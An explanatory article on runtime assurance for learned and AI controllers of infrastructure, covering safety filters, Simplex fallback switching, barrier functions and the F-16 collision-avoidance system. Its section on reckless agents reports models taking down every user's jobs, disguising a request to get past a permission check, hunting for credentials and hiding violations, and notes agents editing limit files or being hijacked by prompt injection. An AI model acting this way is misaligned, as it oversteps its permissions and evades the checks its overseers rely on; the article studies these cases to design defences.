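# Runtime assurance, safety envelopes and hard interlocks for AI controllers of infrastructure

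## What a safety layer does and the ideas behind it

Runtime assurance enforces safety while a system runs by monitoring its controller and overriding it when necessary. Engineers use it in aircraft, road vehicles and robots, and increasingly with controllers learned from data, whose decisions nobody can fully check in advance. Industrial plants have older, related safeguards, including separate shutdown systems and relief valves, which protect the equipment whatever the ordinary controls do.

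Data-centre cooling is a simple example. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind put in direct control of cooling at several data centres. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would change energy use, and the system sent back the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met a list of safety constraints. An earlier version had only recommended actions for human operators to carry out, but this version's instructions went to the machinery without passing through a person.

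A *safety layer* is any part of the system outside the main controller that can limit, replace or stop the controller's actions. It has to be separate because the controller's own calculation can go wrong. In a data center, for example, the controller might order water too warm to cool the servers, or switch a chiller on and off until its compressor wears out.

### The controller and the plant

Control engineers call the system being controlled the *plant*, whether it is a set of chillers, an aircraft or a cloud platform. The plant's *state* is the set of quantities that describe its condition at one moment, and a *command* is an instruction the controller sends to it. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) applied the Google work to a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Their state consisted of 50 values,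 such as temperatures, water flow rates and whether each machine was on. Each command had 12 parts; some switched equipment on or off, and the rest were setpoints.

A *setpoint* is a target value, such as the temperature at which chilled water should leave a chiller. The learned controller only chooses setpoints, which is called *supervisory control*. A local feedback loop compares the measured temperature with the target and moves valves or changes motor speeds to correct the difference. Supervisory control runs much more slowly than this loop, over minutes to hours (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026, *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*).

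Some targets can cause harm even when the local control loops work well. In one of the plants that Zhao and colleagues simulated, raising the chilled water temperature made the chiller roughly 3% more efficient per degree. But with a target above about 8 °C, the pump reached full speed and the plant could no longer hold the temperature of the air it supplied, even though no component had failed.

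The *primary controller* is the high-performing but unverified controller. It may be a person, a learned policy like the one in Luo's buildings, or an AI agent (a language model that acts by calling software tools). A *fallback controller* is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the primary controller's actions would be unsafe.

### Keeping the rules now and keeping them later

Safety rules usually limit the system's state. For example, a temperature must stay below some value, or two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart. The *constraint set* contains every state in which no rule is being broken at that moment, including states from which a violation can no longer be avoided. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. If the only rule is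 not to hit the wall, the car is still in the constraint set even though it is going to crash.

On a dry road, a braking car can lose about 8 metres per second of speed every second. At that rate it needs about 125 metres to stop from 100 miles per hour, and it can stop within two feet only if it is moving at about 7 miles per hour or less.

The *safe set* contains the states from which the rules can still be kept for all future time. For the car, these are the states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance, $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the braking rate. The mathematical property that makes such a set useful is *forward invariance*: a state that starts inside the set stays inside it. Hobbs and colleagues write it as

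$$x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_S \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0$$

where $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$ and $C_S$ is the safe set, which must lie wholly within the constraint set. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at exactly the same rate, so a driver who begins braking with enough room still has enough room at every later moment until the car stops. This also yields a very short safety check. Compare the two distances, and brake before the stopping distance becomes the larger.

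Whether a set of states is forward invariant depends on both the plant and its controller. At a given speed and distance from an obstacle, a car is safe if the driver brakes but will crash if the driver accelerates. Worn brakes shrink the safe set even if the driver follows the same rule.

A cooling plant can get into the same position as the car. Suppose every chiller has stopped and the server room is one degree below its temperature limit. If the chillers need ten minutes to restart and the room will overheat in five, it will exceed the limit whatever anyone does next, but an alarm set at the limit won't have sounded yet. Luo and colleagues found the same difference in practice between meeting a limit now and meeting it later. They could guarantee that each command stayed within the limits on commands, but the controller could keep later sensor readings within their limits only as far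 as its predictions were right.

It is easy to find some safe set, but hard to find one large enough for a system to do useful work. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that a robot in a static room can avoid collisions for ever by never moving. Designers then choose an *operating envelope*, the region of states and actions within which a system may run, and they often leave a margin. Gamble and Gao's team deliberately kept their system to a narrower range than it could have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result.

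### Why engineers bound a learned controller

It is not practical to prove, before a large neural network runs, that it will never take the plant out of the safe set, though such a proof would be the direct way to make the controller trustworthy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Methods for formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, do not scale to models of that size, and an open-ended component has no complete specification to verify it against. The paper concludes that assurance has to come from the system around the model.

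Testing cannot practically show that a controller's failures are rare enough. Hobbs and colleagues note that civil aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years of continuous flying.

A safety argument based on the check also remains valid when the controller changes. Luo's controller retrained its networks every day on the latest data, so a proof about one day's version would not have covered the next day's. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) treats the language model inside a software agent as an opaque controller that its operators replace every few months.

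The check can be simpler than the controller because it has less to do. Someone driving to work has to choose a route, read the traffic and arrive on time, while a braking check needs only a distance, a speed and a braking rate. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex. Simulations by Zhao and colleagues give a small example. Whenever their plant model contained a physically impossible source of free cooling, the learning agent soon exploited it. The researchers did not have to understand the agent's policy to catch this, because the errors showed up at once in the unserved cooling demand and highest supply temperature they reported for each controller.

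With a safety layer, much of the hard work moves into writing the limits and modelling the plant. Luo's team ended up with 59 constraints on commands and 24 on sensor readings. The facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they found it very difficult to list every unacceptable situation beforehand, and some combinations of their rules left the controller with no permitted command. The model matters just as much, because a guarantee derived from it no longer holds if the real plant differs enough from the model. Hobbs and colleagues add that designers who use runtime assurance still need some confidence in the primary controller.

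### The order of the layers

*Command checks* come first, acting before a command reaches the plant. A *safety filter* alters an unsafe command only as much as safety requires, while an *interlock* blocks an action unless stated conditions hold, such as water flowing through a chiller before it starts. Google's system used several checks in sequence. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence and compared the rest with the operators' list of constraints. The data centre's local control system then verified the instructions against its own constraints. The primary controller stays in charge throughout, so a correction at this stage causes little disruption.

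*Fallback control* is used when correcting single commands is not enough. The safety layer transfers control of the plant from the primary controller to the fallback controller. In Luo's buildings, the fallback was the rule-based program that had previously run the chillers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the learned controller handed control back to this program when it had no safe action left. The building then loses the energy savings, which were 9% and 13% at the two sites, but keeps its cooling. Timing is difficult because the fallback controller must take over while the plant can still be saved, and designers have worked out explicit switching rules for this.

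*Independent shutdown* uses a separate system with its own sensors and its own means of stopping the equipment. The system monitors a few critical quantities and *trips* when one crosses a limit, which means it automatically shuts down or disconnects the equipment. The aim is to bring the plant to a *safe state*, in which it can be left without harm, such as stopped, depressurised or disconnected, rather than to keep it running. Engineers in the process industries assign reliability figures to these systems and test them regularly.

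*Physical devices* come last. A relief valve opens when pressure overcomes a spring, and a fuse melts when it carries too much current. Neither contains software, so no command can override it.

Later layers in this sequence use less information and act more bluntly. For example, a command check can use dozens of readings to change one number slightly, while a relief valve responds to a single pressure by venting the vessel's contents.

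Several safety layers protect better than one only if they can fail separately. A *common-cause failure* is a single fault that disables several supposedly independent protections. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives the example of a safety filter that relies on the same corrupted camera stream or map as the planner it is meant to correct. The same problem can arise in cooling plants, where Luo and colleagues found that their temperature sensors drifted over time. If the learned controller, the command check and the shutdown system all read one sensor that has drifted low, all three will treat warm water as cold. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, therefore recommends different technologies (it mentions relief valves), independent utilities and physical separation. HSE's *Control systems* calls for this hierarchy of measures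 even where a high-integrity electronic system provides most of the protection.

### Faults, attackers and reckless agents

A *reckless agent* is a capable agent that damages the plant because it pursues its task without regard for side effects. It need not seek power or have any aim beyond its task. Scientific American wrote in August 2026, after a run of incidents with AI agents, that they "need no independent agenda to cause damage."

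The AI company Anthropic uses "recklessness" in nearly this sense. In its 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, it applies the word to cases in which the model appears to ignore stated or common-sense safety constraints, without making a claim about the model's internal reasoning. In one case, which was close to an infrastructure accident, a researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model ended the job by taking down all similar jobs on the server, for every user. Anthropic's investigators concluded that such incidents were attempts to complete the user's task by unwanted means, and they were fairly confident that no hidden goal was behind them.

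Protective systems in industry deal mostly with random faults. A valve's chance of sticking does not depend on where the protection is thin, so engineers can estimate how often it fails and, if two layers are independent, multiply their probabilities of failure. This calculation does not work for a reckless agent, which may respond to one block by looking for a way around it. In another of Anthropic's cases, a permission check blocked an early version of a model from starting a process with elevated privileges. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get past it by disguising the request. A further check stopped it. Because the first block led to the second attempt, the two tests of the safety layers were not independent.

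An attacker also probes for weak points, but wants to cause damage or gain access, and may wait for the worst moment to use that access. A reckless agent causes damage as a by-product. *Sapien* (2026), a proposal for a policy engine that restricts what agents may do, makes a similar distinction. An attacker can take over an agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Agents can also take harmful actions with no adversary present. For example, a web-browsing agent whose search returned "not found" collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Passwords and network barriers that keep outsiders away are of limited use here because the agent already has legitimate access.

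Anthropic reported that early versions of Mythos Preview searched for credentials they had not been given, and that they tried to conceal a violation in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. There were a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving those early versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, also reports occasional reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that it was transgressing, so stating the rule more clearly is unlikely to be enough to prevent such actions.

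These incidents happened on computer systems, and it is an inference that similar ones could happen with chillers or power lines. Public authorities take that inference seriously. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from CISA in the United States, ASD's ACSC in Australia and other agencies, lists the bypassing of safety processes among the risks of putting AI into the systems that run essential services.

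If an agent can affect a cooling plant only by sending setpoints, a sound command check works equally well whether a bad setpoint comes from a bug, an intruder or an attempt to save too much energy. The safety layer therefore depends on the *no-bypass condition*, the assumption that the primary controller can affect the plant only through that layer. A network that outputs 12 values every five minutes has no obvious way to violate this condition, but an agent with a command line might edit the file that stores the temperature limits.

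## Switching to a trusted fallback controller

The best-known rule for when a fallback controller should take over comes from the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed. An unverified controller runs the plant only as long as a simpler, verified controller could still take over and keep the plant safe.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting task. A programmer has two sorting programs, a slow one with a proof of correctness and a fast one too complicated to prove correct. The fast program runs first, in a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. A quick pass through the output shows whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list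 is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could replace the fast program.

Control is harder because there is often no way to tell whether a command is the right one. But it is enough to know that the plant could still recover afterwards. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the plant unstable and accept all others.

### How the switch works

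In each control cycle, the primary controller reads the plant's state and proposes a command. A *decision module* predicts the state the command would produce by the next cycle. If the fallback controller could keep every safety rule from that state onwards, the module passes the command to the plant. Otherwise, it discards the command and puts the fallback controller in charge. The test that triggers this change is the *switching condition*, and the states from which the fallback can keep every safety rule form its *recoverable region*. This region is a safe set for that fallback only, so a more capable fallback usually has a larger one.

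The fallback does not have to do the primary controller's job. A delivery robot's fallback, for example, might only brake. Zheng and colleagues treat this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex.

Designers also have to decide when the primary controller regains control of the plant. An *unlatched* switch returns control as soon as the switching condition clears, while a *latched* one waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed delay or a person's approval. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the original Simplex designs disabled the primary controller until someone re-enabled it by hand. That is safe, but one bad command can end the mission. Unlatched switches have the opposite problem of *chatter*, in which control flips rapidly back and forth and wears out the machinery.

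### A worked example

Hobbs and colleagues demonstrate the switch on a vehicle moving in a straight line towards a wall. Control engineers call this system a *double integrator* because the command sets the acceleration, which is integrated once to give speed and again to give position. The wall is at position 0, and the vehicle approaches from negative positions. Its acceleration can range from −1 (full braking) to +1, in arbitrary units.

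With a braking rate of 1, the stopping distance at speed $v$ is $v^2/2$, so the vehicle is safe while moving towards the wall if

$$h = -2x - v^2 \ge 0$$

where $x$ is its position. The margin $h$ is twice the distance that would remain between the vehicle and the wall after an emergency stop.

The vehicle starts at rest at −1.75, and the primary controller commands full acceleration throughout. After $t$ seconds the speed is $t$ and the position is $-1.75 + t^2/2$, so the margin is $3.5 - 2t^2$, which reaches zero at about 1.32 seconds. But the decision module runs only every 0.1 seconds, so it has to act at the last check before then.

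| Braking starts at | Position | Speed | Margin $h$ | Vehicle stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | −1.03 | 1.2 | 0.62 | −0.31 |
| 1.3 s | −0.905 | 1.3 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| 1.4 s | −0.77 | 1.4 | −0.42 | 0.21 past the wall |

At 1.3 seconds the vehicle is still safe, so a module that checks only the current state would let it continue. A module that predicts one step ahead calculates a margin of −0.42 and brakes immediately, stopping the vehicle 0.06 short of the wall.

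A simpler design skips the prediction and engages the fallback whenever the margin falls below a fixed threshold. The threshold must be large enough to allow for everything that can happen between two checks. A threshold of 0.1 would fail here because the margin is still 0.12 at 1.3 seconds, and by the next check it is too late. In another of their examples, Hobbs and colleagues print such a rule with the inequality reversed. Code copied from that formula would override the primary controller when the margin is large and leave it in control near the boundary.

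The vehicle also shows how chatter starts. Full braking holds the margin at 0.12, and by 2.4 seconds the speed has fallen to 0.2, low enough that one step of acceleration is safe again. An unlatched switch would return control to the primary controller, which would accelerate, and the fallback would have to take over again 0.1 seconds later.

### Finding the recoverable region

The vehicle's margin has a simple formula because its state is only two numbers. For larger plants, engineers may still be able to compute a recoverable region before the plant runs. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) does this for a simulated microgrid, a small power network with several energy sources of its own. The method starts from a *barrier certificate*, a mathematical function that proves the plant cannot cross from a given region into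 an unsafe one, and uses it to derive switching conditions that take little computation to check. In the simulations, the fallback took over from a neural controller only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, and the safety properties held even when the researchers attacked the neural controller's inputs.

The alternative is to test each state online by simulating the recovery. The decision module calculates where the fallback would take the plant, starting from the predicted next state. The recovery must break no rule on the way and must end in a small set of states already known to be safe. For the vehicle, these are states where it is standing still or moving away from the wall. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so its recovery might end in a holding circle over safe ground.

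Hobbs and colleagues got nearly identical behaviour from the two methods on the double integrator, but the methods differ on harder problems. Offline calculation leaves only a quick lookup at run time, but for a plant with many state variables it may be impossible, or may produce a region so conservative that the fallback keeps taking over. Online simulation adapts easily when the surroundings change, but it needs a fast computer and an accurate model, and its errors grow with the length of the predicted recovery.

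### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses online simulation, with a human pilot as the primary controller. Its only fallback manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. The system continuously predicts the manoeuvre's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. It starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path would touch the terrain plus a buffer. The switch is latched, and the pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

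In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS, which the Air Force had begun fitting in late 2014, pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Castrejon's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, an undated Air Force article from about 2023, credits the system with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft, though the total may be higher now.

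The collision avoidance system's designers required it first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said during development that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

The designers used a 1995 study to define "not interfering" in measurable terms. Pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, interrupt a recovery, or turn the system off.

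Those options make sense because the pilot is competent and wants to survive. A reckless agent acting as the primary controller could use them to disable the protection whenever it interfered with the task. The human operators of an automated plant still need an off switch, but the agent must not be able to reach it.

### Unverified fallbacks and retrained controllers

Classic Simplex requires a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe, and for many plants nobody knows how to build one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement. Its fallback controller produces a plan that starts with the primary controller's proposed command, followed by commands meant to bring the plant to a safe state. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries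 out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

The safety proof takes a few lines. The module starts with a safe plan in storage and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow, however badly both controllers behave. The proof assumes that the module checks plans correctly against an accurate model, and that a safe plan exists at the start.

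Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback used neural networks derived from a collision avoidance system designed for two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, with the required separation set at 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15. Black-Box Simplex also interfered less. In a four-aircraft case where the networks alone were safe, they kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly much straighter courses and come within 1,600 feet of each other.

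Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, trains the learned controller after a switch and can then return control to it. While the fallback controls the plant, the learned controller keeps proposing commands, which are simulated but not carried out. The training algorithm penalises commands that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region. The learned controller regains control when it can run for some time without triggering another switch, or when the plant is far enough from the switching boundary.

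In one test, a simulated rover had to reach a target among obstacles. Over 10,000 runs, the fallback took over 456 times, which allowed about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then ran the learned controller without its safety layer from 1,000 starting points. It met the switching condition in 100 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards. For a simulated artificial pancreas, the number of unrecoverable runs fell from all 1,000 to none after retraining, although the researchers had initially undertrained that controller on purpose.

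Reducing the number of switches is worthwhile even with a good fallback, because the fallback can fail each time it takes over. Hobbs and colleagues give Auto GCAS's reliability as 98%. A fallback that worked 98% of the time would have failed in about nine of the rover's 456 interventions.

How training treats a blocked command strongly affects how safely the controller behaves. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum in two ways. In one, the safety layer replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's, and the controller learned from the replacement. In the other, the controller received a penalty for its own command. Tested from 1,000 starting points, every controller trained on replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every run, and those trained with penalties never did. A controller may therefore come to depend completely on its safety layer if the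 layer corrects its mistakes during training without penalizing them. Penalties carry a different risk with a more capable agent. The rover could avoid them only by driving more safely, but an agent able to alter the sensor readings could avoid them by hiding the danger.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with two verified fallbacks for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. The slower fallback can recover from more states, while the faster one recovers sooner. The researchers computed a recoverable region offline for each fallback and each range of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. As the robot drives, the decision module combines the regions that match the curves ahead and accepts a command if either fallback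 could recover from the resulting state.

Looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in thousands of simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, but not on the real robot with faults injected into the primary controller. The robot broke the one-metre limit with every choice of fallback, in the worst case by more than ten metres. Looking ten steps ahead was enough for each fallback alone but not always for the pair. With 15 steps, the robot never strayed more than 0.68 metres from its path. The slowest check took 4.13 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle, so computing time was not the obstacle. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the proof did not establish that the real robot needed 15 steps. Jäger and colleagues found that number by experiment.

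### Who checks the checker?

A faulty decision module can let a dangerous command through or switch a healthy plant to the fallback unnecessarily. Most designers keep the switching logic and the recovery simple enough to verify thoroughly, because a second module added to check the first could also be faulty.

According to Sha, the verification must show that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the switch or the fallback, that the trusted parts run on time, and that the fallback works despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The first requirement is close to the no-bypass condition, but it concerns faults. An agent editing a configuration file to finish its task is not a fault in the usual sense, so a list of faults written for aircraft software might not include it.

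Engineers can verify the switching logic with *model checking*, which searches a system's possible states for a violation, or with *theorem proving*, which uses software to check each step of a mathematical argument. They often verify each component separately, stating what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and then show that each component's guarantees meet the next one's assumptions. Verification would catch the reversed inequality, because no proof could show that the plant stays in its safe set under that rule. But a proof about an algorithm does not cover mistakes in the program that implements it, and no proof about either one shows that the model matches the real plant.

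The module also depends on its sensors. If the F-16's navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore stays inactive when a component it relies on has failed, leaving the pilot unprotected.

Certification rules usually bar a safety monitor from using outputs of the learned system it checks. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an exception for self-driving cars. A monitor that looks for missed obstacles may use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent of each other. With that estimate, the monitor can release the throttle instead of braking for a car parked in the next lane, and can ignore obstacles further to the side. It may not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could cause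 errors in both the detector and the monitor. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, the car can be at greater risk than with a monitor that uses nothing from the learned system.

The standards body ASTM has turned the Simplex approach into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as the first ASTM standard for runtime assurance. It allows several recovery functions, such as separate ones for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Two of them may be triggered at once, and the switch must then select one. A system that always responds to the most urgent danger first might climb away from a hillside into a no-fly zone. A single system that accounts for every danger together can find a better way out, but it costs more to build and is harder to verify. A second version of the standard allows for designs that filter commands instead of switching controllers.

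Runtime assurance adds parts that can fail and code that an intruder can attack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would meet the requirements, or where engineers can test the primary controller exhaustively.

### When there is no safe fallback

Every guarantee in this family assumes that a safe fallback exists. Black-Box Simplex requires a safe plan before the first command. Bansal and colleagues assume that the car starts in a state with a verified safe action, and that each such action leads to another state that also has a verified safe action.

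The fallback in an artificial pancreas can only turn the insulin pump off, because no controller can take back a dose already given. The decision module therefore has to predict an overdose before the insulin enters the body. In general, the less a fallback can do, the smaller its recoverable region and the earlier it has to step in. If the region is empty, no switching rule can help. Correcting individual commands does not always require a separate fallback controller, but it also requires at least one safe command. Once harm is unavoidable, a controller can only try to limit it.

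A person can sometimes serve as the fallback. The Air Force tests new autonomous controllers on the X-62A, an aircraft that confines them to a "sandbox" narrower than its physical limits. If a controller leaves the sandbox, a human takes over, and the margin gives them time to recover the aircraft. When the human is further away, the plant needs a safe state it can hold until they respond. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that, until someone intervenes, a swarm of aircraft could fly in circles that never cross. Some plants have no such state, because even stopping them does harm.

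## Correcting individual commands with safety filters

In each control cycle, a safety filter works out which commands are permitted in the current state and sends the plant the one closest to the AI controller's request. A permitted request goes through unchanged. The filter therefore avoids handing the whole plant to the fallback controller, as a switch would, when a small change to one command is enough.

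Hobbs and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B(x,u) \ge 0$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the requested command, $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command the plant receives, and $U$ is the set of commands the machinery can carry out. The function $B$ is zero or positive when command $u$ is permitted in state $x$. Finding a suitable $B$ is hard, but if $B$ is linear in the command, a computer can solve the problem quickly enough to repeat it every cycle.

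### The barrier condition

A common choice of $B$ comes from a *control barrier function*. This is a margin $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter lets the margin shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to what is left of it:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h$$

where $a$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. A large margin may fall quickly, while a margin of zero may not fall at all. A margin that obeys this rule can never become negative, so the plant stays in its safe set. For the rule to be usable, every state in the set must also have at least one available command that satisfies it.

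The vehicle approaching a wall at position 0 has the margin $h = -2x - v^2$. Its position changes at the rate $v$ and its speed at the rate $u$, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -2v - 2vu = -2v(1+u)$$

Putting this into the barrier condition and dividing by $2v$, which is positive while the vehicle moves towards the wall, gives a cap on the command:

$$u \le \frac{a\,h}{2v} - 1$$

At position −1 and speed 1, the margin is 1 and the cap is $a/2 - 1$. The table shows what happens to a request for full acceleration, +1, in that state. Its last column applies the same cap to the run in the previous section, in which the vehicle started from rest at −1.75 and the switch began braking at 1.3 seconds.

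| $a$ | Cap at position −1, speed 1 | Command sent | Filter first acts in the earlier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.66 s |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 s |
| 4 | 1 | 1 (unchanged) | 1.10 s |

All three settings keep the vehicle from hitting the wall if the model is exact and the filter acts continuously. With $a = 1$, the filter brakes at half strength although the vehicle has twice the distance it needs to stop. With $a = 4$, the vehicle keeps accelerating and must brake more sharply later. A low value therefore makes the vehicle slower but leaves more room for errors in the model and the sensors.

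Full braking leaves this margin unchanged, so it is always a permitted command. A margin that measured only the distance to the wall would not work, because its rate of change, $-v$, does not depend on the current command. The filter would have nothing to correct.

Digital controllers act in steps, so the equivalent rule for them is that the margin at each step must be at least a fixed fraction of the margin at the step before. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this form as especially natural for learned controllers. It also mentions a use outside robotics, in which learned barrier functions help route computer network traffic while keeping each class of traffic within its service limits.

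### Reachability, prediction and shields

Someone has to find a barrier function before a filter can use it. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the safe set instead. The calculation starts from the states that break a rule and works backwards to every state from which a violation is unavoidable. What remains is the largest safe set the plant has. In the notation of Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, each state and command receives a score:

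$$Q(x,u) = \max\{\,c(x),\; \min_{u'} Q(x^{+},u')\,\}$$

where $c(x)$ measures how badly state $x$ breaks the rules (it is positive only for a violation) and $x^{+}$ is the next state. The score is the worst violation that will occur if the controller issues $u$ now and does its best afterwards. A command is permitted if its score is zero or less.

The resulting filter can wait until the last moment to intervene, so reachability suits systems where unnecessary caution is expensive. But the standard calculation covers the state space with a grid, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts its practical limit at six continuous state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables need a trillion points. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller had 50 variables.

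In each cycle, a *predictive safety filter* searches for a short plan that begins as close as possible to the requested command, breaks no rule and ends in a state already known to be safe. It sends the first command of that plan, then searches again in the next cycle. This avoids computing the whole safe set. The method suits plants that have a good model, enough computing time between commands, and limits that change during operation.

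*Shields* are for plants whose commands are discrete choices, such as starting or stopping a machine. Engineers write the rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about order and time. Suppose at least one of two chillers must always be running, and a stopped chiller takes three time steps to restart. If chiller B began restarting one step ago, the shield blocks any command to stop chiller A until B is running.

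In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues generate shields automatically from such rules and a simplified model of the environment. A program can find the unsafe choices by repeatedly removing states from which a violation could become unavoidable, until there are none left to remove. Discrete choices often have no natural "nearest" alternative, so a shield may give the controller a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the controller chooses it. In the experiments, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

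### Where filters fail

A filter whose mathematics is correct can still fail if its plant model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues simulated a vehicle that had to stay between −1 and 1 but earned its highest rewards outside those limits. One barrier filter was based on a model in which the vehicle could change speed instantly. When the parameter that plays the role of $a$ had a cautious setting of 0.5, 99.95% of runs that began in the safe set stayed within the limits, but none did when it was set to 3. A barrier that accounted for the acceleration limit had no violations and earned more reward than the cautious version of the wrong barrier. If the barrier is wrong, the setting that normally trades caution for speed can also determine whether the plant stays safe.

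A more detailed model may help, though Hobbs and colleagues warn that such models take a great deal of work and sometimes predict worse than simpler ones. The alternative is a *robust barrier*, which must satisfy the condition for every disturbance within a stated range. Suppose wind can add up to 0.2 to the vehicle's acceleration. In the worst case, full braking then slows the vehicle at a rate of only 0.8, so the margin becomes $-1.6x - v^2$. At position −1 and speed 1, the margin falls from 1 to 0.6. With $a = 2$, the filter now changes a request for full acceleration to −0.4, rather than to 0 as it did without the wind.

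A gust of 0.3 would still exceed what the designer assumed. Hsu and colleagues argue that every safety guarantee applies only under particular operating conditions, and that engineers should state those conditions explicitly. A disturbance outside them can push the plant out of its safe set, so designers add a controller that steers the plant back if recovery is still possible.

Sometimes the filter finds no permitted command, because the plant has already left the safe set or because two rules conflict. Backup trajectories prevent many such cases. The filter simulates a known recovery manoeuvre, as some switches do, and keeps the plant in the region from which that manoeuvre can recover it. Starting the manoeuvre is then always a permitted command.

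When a violation is unavoidable, the filter can still search for the least harmful command. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to change the requested command as little as possible, with a heavy penalty for predicted harm. The network was thus trained to choose the nearest safe command, or the least harmful one if no safe command exists. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that had to stay out of a space representing a person, even after a hard push. The robot was allowed to fall over, and it learned to fall away from the person.

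It stayed clear in 85% of runs, the same as the best of several barrier filters based on a simplified model, compared with 22% without a filter. In the runs where every method failed, its deepest intrusion averaged 0.153, against 0.165 to 0.175 for the barrier filters, which is a small improvement compared with the variation between runs.

The humanoid has 29 joints, far too many for a grid, so the network learned its safety scores from simulation. In a walking task without pushes, the learned filter kept the robot clear in 99.95% of runs and retained 97% of the unfiltered controller's task score. The two most cautious barrier filters were equally safe but scored lower. Zhang and colleagues state that their learned filter has no formal guarantee.

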